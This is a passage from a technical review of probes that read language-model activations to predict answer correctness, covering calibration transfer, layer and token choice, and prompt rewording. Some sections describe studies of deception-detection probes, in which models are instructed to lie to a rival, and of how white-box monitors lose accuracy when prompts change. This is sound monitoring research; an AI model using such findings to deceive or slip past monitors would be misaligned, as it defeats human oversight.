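A probe can stop ranking right answers above wrong ones when the questions change, because the information about correctness lies along a different direction in the activations. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) projects activations onto two directions that best predict whether an answer is factually correct. Right and wrong answers partly separate when the directions come from the same dataset, separate less when they come from other datasets, and barely separate when they come from a different task. A new probe trained on the new data still works, which shows that the activations still contain information about correctness.

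In the invented example of an overconfident probe, where cos θ was 0.8, answers with a score of 2.0 were right 70 percent of the time. If the true direction for new questions is further from the probe's weights, so that cos θ is 0.3, and nothing else changes, answers with that score are right only about 56 percent of the time. A base-rate correction can't fix this, because the base rate hasn't changed. A new calibration map would correct the probabilities, but only a new probe could rank right answers above wrong ones as reliably as before.

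*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) finds a similar pattern across many kinds of probe input. Activations do best on familiar data but lose much of that advantage on new tasks. Simpler features, such as summaries of the token probabilities, perform more consistently. The features with the best AUROC aren't always the best calibrated on new tasks.

### Other languages

Translated questions make a cleaner test because the content stays the same. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3 8B's answers in French and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table shows their results on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions that they made open-ended. The last column is for probes trained on the language in that row.

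| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC: French probe | ECE: French probe | ECE: own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Polish | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Japanese | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The AUROC is nearly the same for all five new languages, but the ECE is twice as high for Russian as for Spanish. Probes trained on each language are about equally well calibrated, so Russian isn't intrinsically harder to calibrate. The ranking worsened more on the other dataset, MKQA, where the AUROC fell from 0.82 in French to 0.64 in Japanese.

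Kyriakou and colleagues compared all pairs of languages and concluded that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. They suggest that the likely reason is a change in base rate, but this explains little of the Russian result. The drop in accuracy from 27 to 22 percent multiplies the odds by 0.76, which lowers a probability by at most seven points, yet the ECE is 0.42. English has the largest difference in accuracy but one of the smaller calibration errors. Something else about the scores must have changed in Russian.

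*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) also finds that probes trained in English rank problems in other languages fairly well but lose much of their calibration. The same probe output corresponds to different success rates in different languages. Spreading the labels across several languages, without adding more, brings the outputs closer to the observed rates. This is an easy choice for anyone who knows in advance which languages they will need.

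### Borrowing a calibration map

Maps for stated confidence or token probabilities are no safer to reuse than maps for probes. Ma and colleagues fitted maps to Llama 3.1 8B's average probability for its answer tokens on an easy set of mathematics problems (GSM8K, 82 percent right) and a hard one (GSMHard, 35 percent right). Isotonic regression fitted on the easy set reduced the ECE on the hard set by 0.209, but fitting it on the hard set increased the ECE on the easy set by 0.189. The model is overconfident on both sets but much more so on the hard one, so the easy set's map corrects too little and the hard set's map corrects too much. Even the successful transfer left an ECE of about 0.41. Moving maps between models could be worse, as one fitted on Qwen3 4B's answers to the easy set raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.458.

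The difference in accuracy between two domains can't, in general, show whether a map will transfer from one to the other. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this use of accuracy gaps on judge models, which read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then write a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the candidate is. The paper also illustrates the problem with a small example. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and both numbers are calibrated. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, the answers given 0.25 are right 75 percent of the time and those given 0.75 are right 25 percent. Accuracy is 50 percent in all three domains, so the accuracy gap is zero in both transfers, but the average calibration error is 0 in the first new domain and 0.5 in the second.

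The unlabelled scores are also the same in both new domains, so they don't help distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove that without some assumption about the new domain, any method that uses only old labels and new scores can be off by at least 0.25.

The accuracy gap between two domains helps set a lower limit on calibration error, which is always at least as large as the difference between accuracy and the average output. If the map's average output matched accuracy in the old domain, its calibration error in the new one is at least the difference between the change in accuracy and the change in average output. The two changes cancelled on EntityQuestions but not on MATH-500.

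In the main experiment, eight small judges scored 40 answers in each of eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. Afrin and Shihab applied the maps from each domain to every other domain, for 448 transfers in total. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after borrowing a Platt map was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. In both sets of answers, the judge's Brier score on a few labelled answers from the new domain was a better predictor of how well a recalibrated judge would do there.

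They also turned the lower bound into a formal test that can reject a borrowed map. With 16 labels from each domain, the test never rejected a map. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13 percent of the maps that were off by more than 0.10, and that many labels would be enough to fit a new map.

### What 16 labels from the new domain achieve

Afrin and Shihab compared borrowed maps with maps fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new domain. A negative change in the table is an improvement over the judge's raw numbers.

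| Map | Labels from new domain | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, from one other domain | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with an estimated base-rate correction | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, from one other domain | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from the seven other domains | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, from the new domain | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, from the new domain | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

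The second row tests the label-free version of the base-rate correction, the only method that made the scores worse on average. The algorithm itself worked when the researchers simulated a shift that changed only the base rate, improving the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Using the true base rate improved it to 0.173. Real changes of domain evidently break the assumption that the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same.

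Another label-free method gives more weight to old answers whose questions resemble the new ones. This is the proper remedy for covariate shift, and it worked in a simulation. It had no effect on the real domains because there were no similar old questions to give more weight to. A simple classifier could tell the questions of two domains apart almost perfectly.

Sixteen labels gave the best result, lowering the average Brier score by 0.171, from 0.414 to 0.243. This is only slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from writing 0.50 for every answer. The judges were bad at ranking, with an average AUROC of 0.61. The labels mostly helped by setting a temperature high enough to move extreme scores towards the middle, which prevented a lot of harm but didn't make the judges informative.

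The results were better for four stronger judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their raw Brier score was 0.299, and a Platt map fitted on 16 new labels improved it to about 0.18. Platt maps borrowed from another domain made 55 percent of their transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded), the only commercial model in the study, borrowed maps also worsened the Brier score, by 0.052 on average, and 16 new labels improved it by the same amount. Part of the gain from new labels probably comes just from learning the new base rate through the Platt map's constant. With only 24 test answers per domain, these averages are more informative than any single transfer.

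For a probe, this suggests keeping the weights and using a small set of new labels to refit the map to probabilities. With 16 labels, the earlier rule of thumb gives a typical error of about 0.11 for one fitted parameter and 0.16 for two. That is too coarse to distinguish 60 percent from 70 percent, but precise enough to show that an average output of 0.60 is too low when 94 percent of answers are right.

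### Rare and late outcomes

Research claims are a hard case because nobody knows what fraction of them are right. Suppose a probe calibrated on questions where half the answers are right returns 0.70 for an AI's claim about an experimental effect. The corrected probability is 0.37 if a fifth of such claims are right, 0.21 if a tenth are, and 0.11 if a twentieth are. These corrections assume that right and wrong research claims have the same score distributions as right and wrong answers to the original questions, and the results above give little reason to expect that.

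Sixteen checked claims would help less here than they did for the judges. If a tenth of the claims are correct, there is a 19 percent chance that none of the 16 is, and a Platt map can't be fitted to labels that are all the same. Checking 100 claims would give the base rate to within about three points but yield only about ten correct claims, too few to show how their scores are distributed. The number of correct claims limits the map, and getting 50 of them would take about 500 checks.

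Late outcomes cause a different problem, since the claims that someone can check within a week may not be typical. If 60 percent of the claims that are quick to check hold up but only 20 percent of the slow ones do, a map fitted after the first month has the wrong base rate for the claims still unchecked. Choosing at random which claims to check, and then waiting for the slow ones, avoids this bias. But the developer may well have replaced the model by then, and a probe trained on the old model's activations may not work on the new one. Xi and colleagues limit their method to short, checkable answers partly because open-ended work doesn't supply stable labels for training a probe.

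Recalibrated stated confidence has the same weakness. Suppose someone fits maps for both the probe and the stated number on the same trivia questions, and both then return 0.70 for a research claim. Their agreement is weak evidence that 0.70 is right, because both maps have the trivia base rate built in. If only a tenth of such research claims are true, both numbers could be 49 points too high.

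## How the layer and token position change the reading

Whoever builds a probe chooses which layer and token position it reads. Different choices can give different probabilities for the same answer, even if the questions stay the same.

### Two layers, two numbers

Probes at different layers have different weights, so their scores are on different scales. In the running example, a probe gave an answer a score of 2.0, which its Platt map (a = 0.5, b = −0.4) converted to 0.65. Suppose a second probe, six layers later, gives the same answer a score of 0.9, and its own map (a = 1.2, b = −0.3) converts that to σ(0.78), or 0.69. The calibrated probabilities are 4 percentage points apart, whereas the sigmoids of the raw scores, 0.88 and 0.71, are 17 points apart. Using the first probe's map on the second score would have given 0.51 instead of 0.69.

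*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* picks the layer whose calibrated probabilities have the lowest log loss. It measures that loss on the same answers used to fit the maps, so it uses the result only to choose a layer, not as an independent test of calibration.

Two calibrated probes can give the same answer different probabilities. One might assign 0.6 to that answer and to a group of others, 60 percent of which are right, while the other assigns 0.8 to it and to a different group, 80 percent of which are right. If the AI stated 70 percent confidence in the answer, that would look too high compared with the first probe and too low compared with the second.

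### Choosing the best layer

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a large family of methods that try every layer and keep the one that performs best. This is reasonable, but the chosen layer's score is too high if it comes from the same answers used to choose the layer.

Suppose a model has 36 layers, and a probe at each layer has a true AUROC of 0.75. With 150 right and 150 wrong test answers, chance moves each measured AUROC by about 0.03. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 36 measured AUROCs would average about 0.81, but the same layer would average 0.75 on new test answers. In practice, the errors are mostly shared across layers because the probes are tested on the same answers. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.77.

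The choice of layer often matters little on familiar data. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the layer it uses with the best layer for three models and three concepts, and the largest gap in AUROC is 0.006.

The choice of layer matters more on new data. Mishra and colleagues found that AUROC dropped by about 0.10 on new writing styles when they chose the best layer for each style using the same answers that measured the result. The drop grew to 0.16 when they chose one layer per model using only textbook-style statements, which is closer to what someone would see in practice without labels in the new style. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) chooses the layer using labelled data from other domains, rather than the test answers, and keeps it fixed for the new domain.

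Xi and colleagues chose among 1,760 probe configurations for Qwen3-14B using only TriviaQA validation questions. Forty configurations had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best, so those questions gave little basis for choosing among them. The table shows how much these forty differed on other question collections.

| Questions | ECE: chosen probe | ECE: worst of the 40 | ECE: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
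| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.661 |

Even the worst of the 40 was much better calibrated than the stated confidence. But an equally reasonable choice of layer and penalty could have made the ECE on EntityQuestions more than five times as high.

### How deep the signal lies

Trained probes tend to work best somewhat past the middle of the network. Xi and colleagues found that performance reached a broad plateau at roughly 60 to 65 percent of the depth, around layers 21 to 27 of 40 in Qwen and 20 to 24 of 34 in Ministral. Probes at early layers did better than chance. Closer to the output, performance declined on datasets the probe hadn't trained on, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Layer choice made little difference when using the probe to choose between answers to the same question. Picking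 the answer with the highest probe score gave 75 to 78 percent accuracy on TriviaQA at all 40 layers.

Sarfati and colleagues found the best ranking at layers 19 to 24 of the forecasting model's 36 layers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, chose layers 23 and 24 for mathematics with two Qwen3 models. *KA2L* (2026), by contrast, finds that probes generally improve towards the deeper layers, rising steadily in Llama 3.1 8B and levelling off earlier in Phi-3.5-mini.

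Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict disagreement between sampled answers, not correctness, and looked for the depth at which this signal first appears. They trained the probes on the last token of the prompt at 21 depths, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5. They defined the onset as the first depth where probes reached an AUROC of 0.65 both there and at the next depth.

The average onset was about 7 percent of the model's depth for factual recall and 28 percent for mathematical reasoning. In nine of the 11 recall cases (combinations of model and question set), the onset was at 5 percent, which is the first or second layer. Five of the 13 reasoning cases also had an onset at 5 percent, but the four that used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had onsets between 30 and 60 percent. Without GSM8K, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points.

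The researchers designed this sweep after seeing that their pre-registered test at five depths only marginally supported the gap (p = 0.052 in a permutation test). The finer sweep gave p = 0.004, but it reused the same generated answers, so it is not an independent replication.

### What the question's words predict

An early onset might reflect the wording of the question rather than an early signal of whether the model can recall a fact. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probe at the onset layer with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question and no activations. The classifier ignores word order and gives rare words more weight. In nine of the 11 recall cases, the probe did no better than the classifier. For example, with Qwen2.5-1.5B and questions about well-known subjects, the probe had an AUROC of 0.864 and the classifier 0.882.

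The early probe may therefore be detecting the kinds of questions that tend to produce inconsistent answers. That signal can still yield calibrated probabilities, but anyone could get it from the question alone.

Deeper layers seem to add information that a bag-of-words classifier misses. In all 11 recall cases, the best probe from 21 depths beat that classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Part of that lead comes from choosing the best depth using the same answers on which the probes were scored.

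Similar controls limit other claims about probes:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness from activations and from features of the prompt. Activations improve accuracy by 2.4 percentage points overall, but reduce it by 2.5 points on obscure questions.
- Subhnil and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.81 for the probe and 0.77 for the text classifier.
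- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. In 237 pairs of answers to the same question, a classifier that saw only the words ranked 76 percent correctly, compared with 71 percent for the probe.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a probe just after the model's first answer to predict whether its second answer will be right. Adding the probe to several other signals, including stated confidence and token probabilities, raises the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, but adding features of the text doesn't help.

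### What the probe can read at each position

An activation can carry information only from its own token and earlier ones, so the token position limits what a probe can detect and which event its probability can describe.

| Position | Information available | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The question and any documents supplied with it | The model's chance of answering the question correctly |
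| During the reasoning | The reasoning so far as well | The chance that this attempt will end in a right answer |
| Just before the answer | All the reasoning, often including a draft answer | The chance that the answer about to follow is right |
| Just after the answer | The exact answer as well | The chance that this answer is right |
| Pooled over the text | A blend of all the positions included | Depends on where the text is cut off |

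**End of the prompt.** In the forecasting study, probes that stopped at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, similar to that of the probe that read until late in the reasoning. This fits Sarfati and colleagues' finding that reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points in a larger model from the same family. Mathematics may be different, since the model does much of the work after the prompt. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, end-of-prompt probes on GSM8K never exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at predicting disagreement.

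Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, at every step of a model's reasoning, whether the final answer would be right. To find out where wrong attempts had failed, they restarted the model from intermediate steps and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Some attempts were recoverable until one particular step, after which almost no continuation succeeded. At the end of these attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model's probe still gave a probability of 0.5 or more that the answer would be right in 81 percent of cases. The probe was calibrated overall, which is possible because wrong attempts were a minority. No single probe they tested located the step where attempts became unrecoverable better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning, so a dip in a probe's output is weak evidence of where an error occurred.

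Xi and colleagues compared seven positions, from the first token after the reasoning to the token containing the stated confidence. They chose the last token before the answer because only that position gave stable results across models, datasets and sampling temperatures. It was always the best position or close to it.

A probe applied just after the answer can use the exact answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* trains two probes on the same layer, one to predict whether the model will judge its answer correct and one to predict how reliably it can retrieve the information. Their weights are nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.007), so confidence in an answer seems to be partly separate from confidence on the question, even within one activation.

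Averaging activations over tokens makes a probe less dependent on one position, but a brief signal in a long text may barely change the average. *From Signals to Transfer* finds little difference in ranking between mean-pooled activations (average AUROC 0.828) and last-token activations (0.819).

Pooling also makes it easier for a probe to detect the prompt's wording. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, put wrong intermediate results into arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. At layer 0, before the model has done any computation, a last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.5 because the last token was the same in every prompt. Mean-pooled activations were informative even at shallow layers because the average includes the altered text. At the best layers, detection exceeded 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the error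 would make the final answer wrong.

### Leaked answers and leaked numbers

If a model writes "I'm about 85% sure" while reasoning, later activations can encode that number. A probe trained on those activations may just learn to convert the number into a success rate. The probe's probabilities could then be well calibrated without being an independent check on the model's stated confidence.

In the setup used by Xi and colleagues, the probe can detect a confidence the model has already written. Their prompt for Qwen asks the model to think about its confidence before answering, and about 22 percent of responses include a confidence in the reasoning. Detecting that number can't explain the probe's whole advantage, since the probe ranked answers much better than the stated confidence did, but it makes the probe a less independent check on those responses.

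If the model's reasoning leaks the answer before the probed token, as in "so it must be York", the probe can assess York in particular. This is useful for checking the answer, but the result no longer shows what could be read from the activations before the model settled on York. The leak also gives the probe an unfair advantage over a confidence stated before the reasoning.

Cutting the text just before the final answer leaves in any earlier drafts of it. One can instead cut the text at the first mention of an answer or a confidence, or repeat the test using only responses without leaks, as Sarfati and colleagues did. Answers can also leak through a software bug. An early version of the audit's code kept recording after the prompt had ended, so the supposed prompt activations included some from answer tokens. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the error and added an automatic test for it.

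### Combining layers

*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, a method that combines several layers instead of choosing one, without training a probe. EAGLE prompts the model to rate its answer from 0 to 9 and takes the last few layers' activations at the position where the model is about to write the digit. The model's output matrix converts each layer's activations into scores for the ten digits. EAGLE averages these scores across layers, applies the softmax function, and uses the expected value of the digit as the confidence.

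The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA for several versions.

| Layers | What is averaged across layers | Final number | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Nothing | Most likely digit | 0.279 | 0.316 |
| Last only | Nothing | Expected value | 0.188 | 0.305 |
| Last few | Probabilities | Expected value | 0.635 | 0.641 |
| Last few | Scores before softmax | Expected value | 0.017 | 0.221 |

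The last version is the full method, and the improvement for Llama is large, but its AUROC is only 0.615, so it still ranks answers poorly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama has an ECE of 0.004 and an AUROC of 0.55. It would get both scores if its confidences stayed close to its overall accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also tuned the method on labelled questions, which may have helped bring the average confidence close to the accuracy.

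EAGLE works best with the last few layers, whereas the trained probes of Xi and colleagues work best with earlier layers. This is probably because EAGLE uses the model's own output matrix, which is designed for the final layer, while a trained probe learns separate weights for whichever layer it reads.

Trained probes can also be combined, but the right formula depends on how much evidence they share. Suppose half of all answers are right, and probes at two layers each give an answer a 0.8 probability of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. If both probes detect the same evidence, the combined probability is still 0.8. If their evidence is independent among right answers and among wrong ones, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires labelled answers. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses labelled answers to fit a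 regression that combines information from many layers into one score, which then needs its own calibration map.

### Disagreement between layers as an error bar

Calibrated probes at seven neighbouring layers might give an answer probabilities between 0.67 and 0.73. Reporting this as 0.70 ± 0.03 would understate the uncertainty, because the range mostly shows how similar the probes are. Each layer adds an update to the vector from the layer before, so neighbouring activations overlap heavily. The probes also share their training questions, grading errors and base rate. In the earlier example where the base rate fell from 50 to 10 percent, all seven could still return about 0.70 when the correct probability was 0.21.

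Wide disagreement is also hard to interpret, because it can come from how the probes were trained. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers with different labels and training settings. They compared wrong attempts that one step had made unrecoverable with wrong attempts that stayed recoverable. One probe scored the unrecoverable attempt higher in 76 percent of pairs, and the other in only 40 percent.

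Disagreement between layers could be a useful warning if it predicts errors. To test this, one can split labelled answers into those with a narrow range of probabilities across layers and those with a wide range, then compare the two groups' Brier scores. To put an error bar on the calibrated probability, one can resample the labelled questions many times, refit the probe and its calibration map each time, and measure how much the probability varies. This captures the uncertainty from a limited number of labels, but not the error from using the probe on a different kind of question.

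## How the prompt changes both numbers

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change both the probe's probability and the stated confidence, sometimes by more than the gap between them, even though it shouldn't change how likely a given answer is to be right.

### Three effects of a new wording

A different prompt may change the model's answer. The probe's probability then refers to a different event, so a drop from 0.65 to 0.30 isn't necessarily an error.

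The model may also give the same answer with different activations. If h is the old activation and h′ the new one, a linear probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h). In the running example, the Platt map (a = 0.5, b = −0.4) converts the score of 2.0 to a probability of 0.65. If a paraphrase lowers the score to 1.0, the probability falls to 0.52, although the answer is the same and just as likely to be right.

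Finally, someone may refit the probe by training it again on activations from the new prompt. This changes w and b too, so the old and new scores aren't comparable unless someone has checked the two probes against each other.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured how much refitting can matter. The system prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and told it to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu worded the instruction about rivals in 15 ways and ran 1,000 rounds with each. Using only rounds with an ally, Jayabahu trained probes to predict the true bit from the final layer's activations just before the model answered. The main test used only rounds with a rival.

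A probe trained on a reference wording and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 wordings. When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each wording, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The largest gap was on one wording, where the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the same rounds.

An AUROC of 0.080 means that the refitted probe ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which one the probe learns to predict. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that predicts the answer the model should give ranks nearly every pair backwards. Both probes were right on every held-out round with an ally, so testing them on more of those rounds wouldn't have revealed the difference. Someone who saw only the refitted result might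 have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

When the wording changed, the activations in rounds with an ally moved by an average of 24 percent of their length at the final layer and 8 percent at layer 4. The frozen probe still ranked the bits well. This could happen if most of the movement is in directions that w ignores, or if it shifts all the scores by a similar amount. The second would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities wrong. In rounds with an ally, the frozen probe's accuracy, which depends on where the scores are centred, fell as low as 0.79 for some wordings.

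A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. In a version of the game where Gemma 2 9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe fitted on the original game and then frozen fell to an AUROC of 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes.

### What the 70.6 percent figure measures

Jayabahu also cites a finding that the prompt used to fit a probe explains 70.6 percent of the variance in probe AUROC. The figure comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, in which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They placed the same factual statements after system prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and trained each probe to identify which kind of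 prompt came before a statement. They varied four things and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each explained.

| What varied | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Collection of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens included | 0.6% | 0.3% |

All the probes for a model scored the same test responses, so the 70.6 percent describes how the choice of training prompts changes the probe, not how a frozen probe's score changes when a user rewords a question. The figure probably overstates how much refitting would change a correctness probe. In this design the pair of prompts defines the label, so a pair about bluffing trains a different detector from a pair about concealment. A correctness probe's labels come from grading and keep their meaning when the prompt changes. The small share for layers comes from only three of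 Gemma's 42 layers, so it isn't evidence that the choice of layer rarely matters.

The effect can still be large in a single case. On one set of prompts that pressure a model to lie, the default pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the second pair using results on the same set, so 0.697 is somewhat inflated.

### How well frozen probes cope with new wording

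The largest drop is in Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on right answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Each test used 106 questions, and results were similar whether the questions were paraphrased by swapping words, restructuring sentences, or translating into another language and back.

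Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend heavily on the surface wording of the questions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions from another collection, whose wording differs far more from the training questions than a paraphrase does. Oddly, swapping a few words also hurt the probes' performance as much as restructuring the sentence. Something else about the paraphrase test may have changed. These probes detect which copy of a model produced the activations, not whether an answer is right, so we can't infer much from this result about how much paraphrasing would hurt a correctness probe.

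In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran a test that is closer to ordinary use. They trained probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions, using a prompt that told the model to reply with only a letter. They then froze the probes and removed that instruction, leaving the question, the options and the word "Answer:". The labels stayed the same because the correct option doesn't depend on the prompt.

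Bakker and Louizos also tried "anchored" probes, which replace each activation with its angles to the activations of 300 fixed examples. Because the examples are the same for every model, a probe trained on one model can run on another. The results in the table are averages over six question sets.

| Probe | AUROC, original prompt | Change with the minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.934 | −0.111 |
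| Anchored, trained on the same model | 0.937 | −0.081 |
| Anchored, trained on another model | 0.896 | about 0.01 |

The probe trained on another model performs worst before the prompt changes and best afterward. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on the same model partly rely on features that work only for that model and that prompt style, though they call this tentative because they tested only one family of prompt changes. Deleting one line of instructions lowered an ordinary probe's AUROC by more than 0.1, even though the questions stayed the same.

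### When retraining doesn't help

A frozen probe can fail on new wording because its weights no longer fit, or because right and wrong statements have become harder to separate in the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested for the second problem by training and testing new probes on each altered version of the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated statements into French and Spanish, and negated them.

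They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. On simple true-or-false statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose, even though each probe was trained on text altered in the same way. The same happened on three other datasets and across four model families. Performance fell most steeply for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and barely fell for Gemma 3 4B.

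Translation lowered the AUROC more than its perplexity would predict, perhaps partly because machine translation garbled some statements. Negation barely harmed the retrained nonlinear probes. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, so Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probes and not to the activations. Mishra and colleagues saw an example of this failure in their medical study, where their probe gave a raw output of 0.000 to the correct statement that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent". If Haller and colleagues are right, adding negated statements to the training data should fix such errors.

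These tests exaggerate what most users would see, since few people write in Yoda's word order. Haller and colleagues didn't test natural paraphrases, because they found it hard to generate ones that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar to the model. They also didn't separate cases where the model would still answer correctly from cases where the altered text confused it. If a typo stops the model from recognising a name, the model's activations should change.

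### Natural changes of style

The medical study is more reassuring. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite textbook statements in the style of a patient, a doctor taking notes or someone chatting online. Every prompt ended with the same yes-or-no question about whether the answer was correct, and the probe read the last token of that question. The table averages their four models.

| Style | AUROC | ECE of raw outputs |
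|---|---|---|
| Textbook (used for training) | 0.775 | 0.22 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.28 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.32 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.34 |

AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, and by 0.08 when a different model rewrote the statements. Mishra and colleagues call the probe largely robust to style, partly because moving to another exam collection hurt its performance up to twice as much. That description is a bit generous, because a fall from 0.775 to an average of 0.685 removes about a third of the probe's advantage over chance. The drop is still far smaller than the one in Zolfaghari's test.

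The probes also worked on 84 questions that real patients had posted online for the two larger models, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68. The AUROCs for the two smaller models were 0.61 and 0.54. The forum questions differ from the exam questions in topic as well as style, so wording may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

Calibration also worsens, with the ECE rising from 0.22 to 0.34. Half of the statements in each style are true, so a change in base rate can't explain the increase. A Platt map fitted on textbook statements would therefore give unreliable probabilities for clinical notes, even where the probe still ranks the notes better than chance.

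### Stated confidence changes with the format

Stated confidence has problems similar to the probe's. Ghosh and colleagues compared how their five small models ranked the same questions in three formats: the percentage, the verbal label and the choice to answer or pass. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, the rankings should be similar. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance.

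| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.13 |
| Percentage and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

None of the correlations came close to 0.60. The negative correlation is small, but its 95 percent interval (−0.11 to −0.03) excludes zero, so the models were slightly more likely to pass on questions where they had stated a higher percentage.

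Nearly nine in ten of the percentages were 90 or higher, so the ranking depends mostly on whether a model wrote 90, 95 or 100. This helps explain the near-zero correlation, but it explains less well why the labels and the decisions to pass also agreed so poorly. The results suggest that either these models had no stable confidence that all three formats could measure, or at least two of the formats measured it badly.

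Larger models may be more consistent. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B ranked answers about equally well with verbal classes and with percentages. Its confidence in a particular answer may still depend on the format, because a model can rank answers equally well in two formats while expressing different confidence in many of them.

Researchers must also choose how to convert confidence words into numbers. Ghosh and colleagues first gave each label a value equal to the measured accuracy of the answers that carried it, then switched to fixed values because the method was circular. A label scored by its own accuracy looks calibrated however the model uses it. For the same reason, anyone who fits a calibration map to stated confidence should fit it on separate answers and use it only with the format it was fitted on, including whether the model solves and rates the question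 in one prompt or two.

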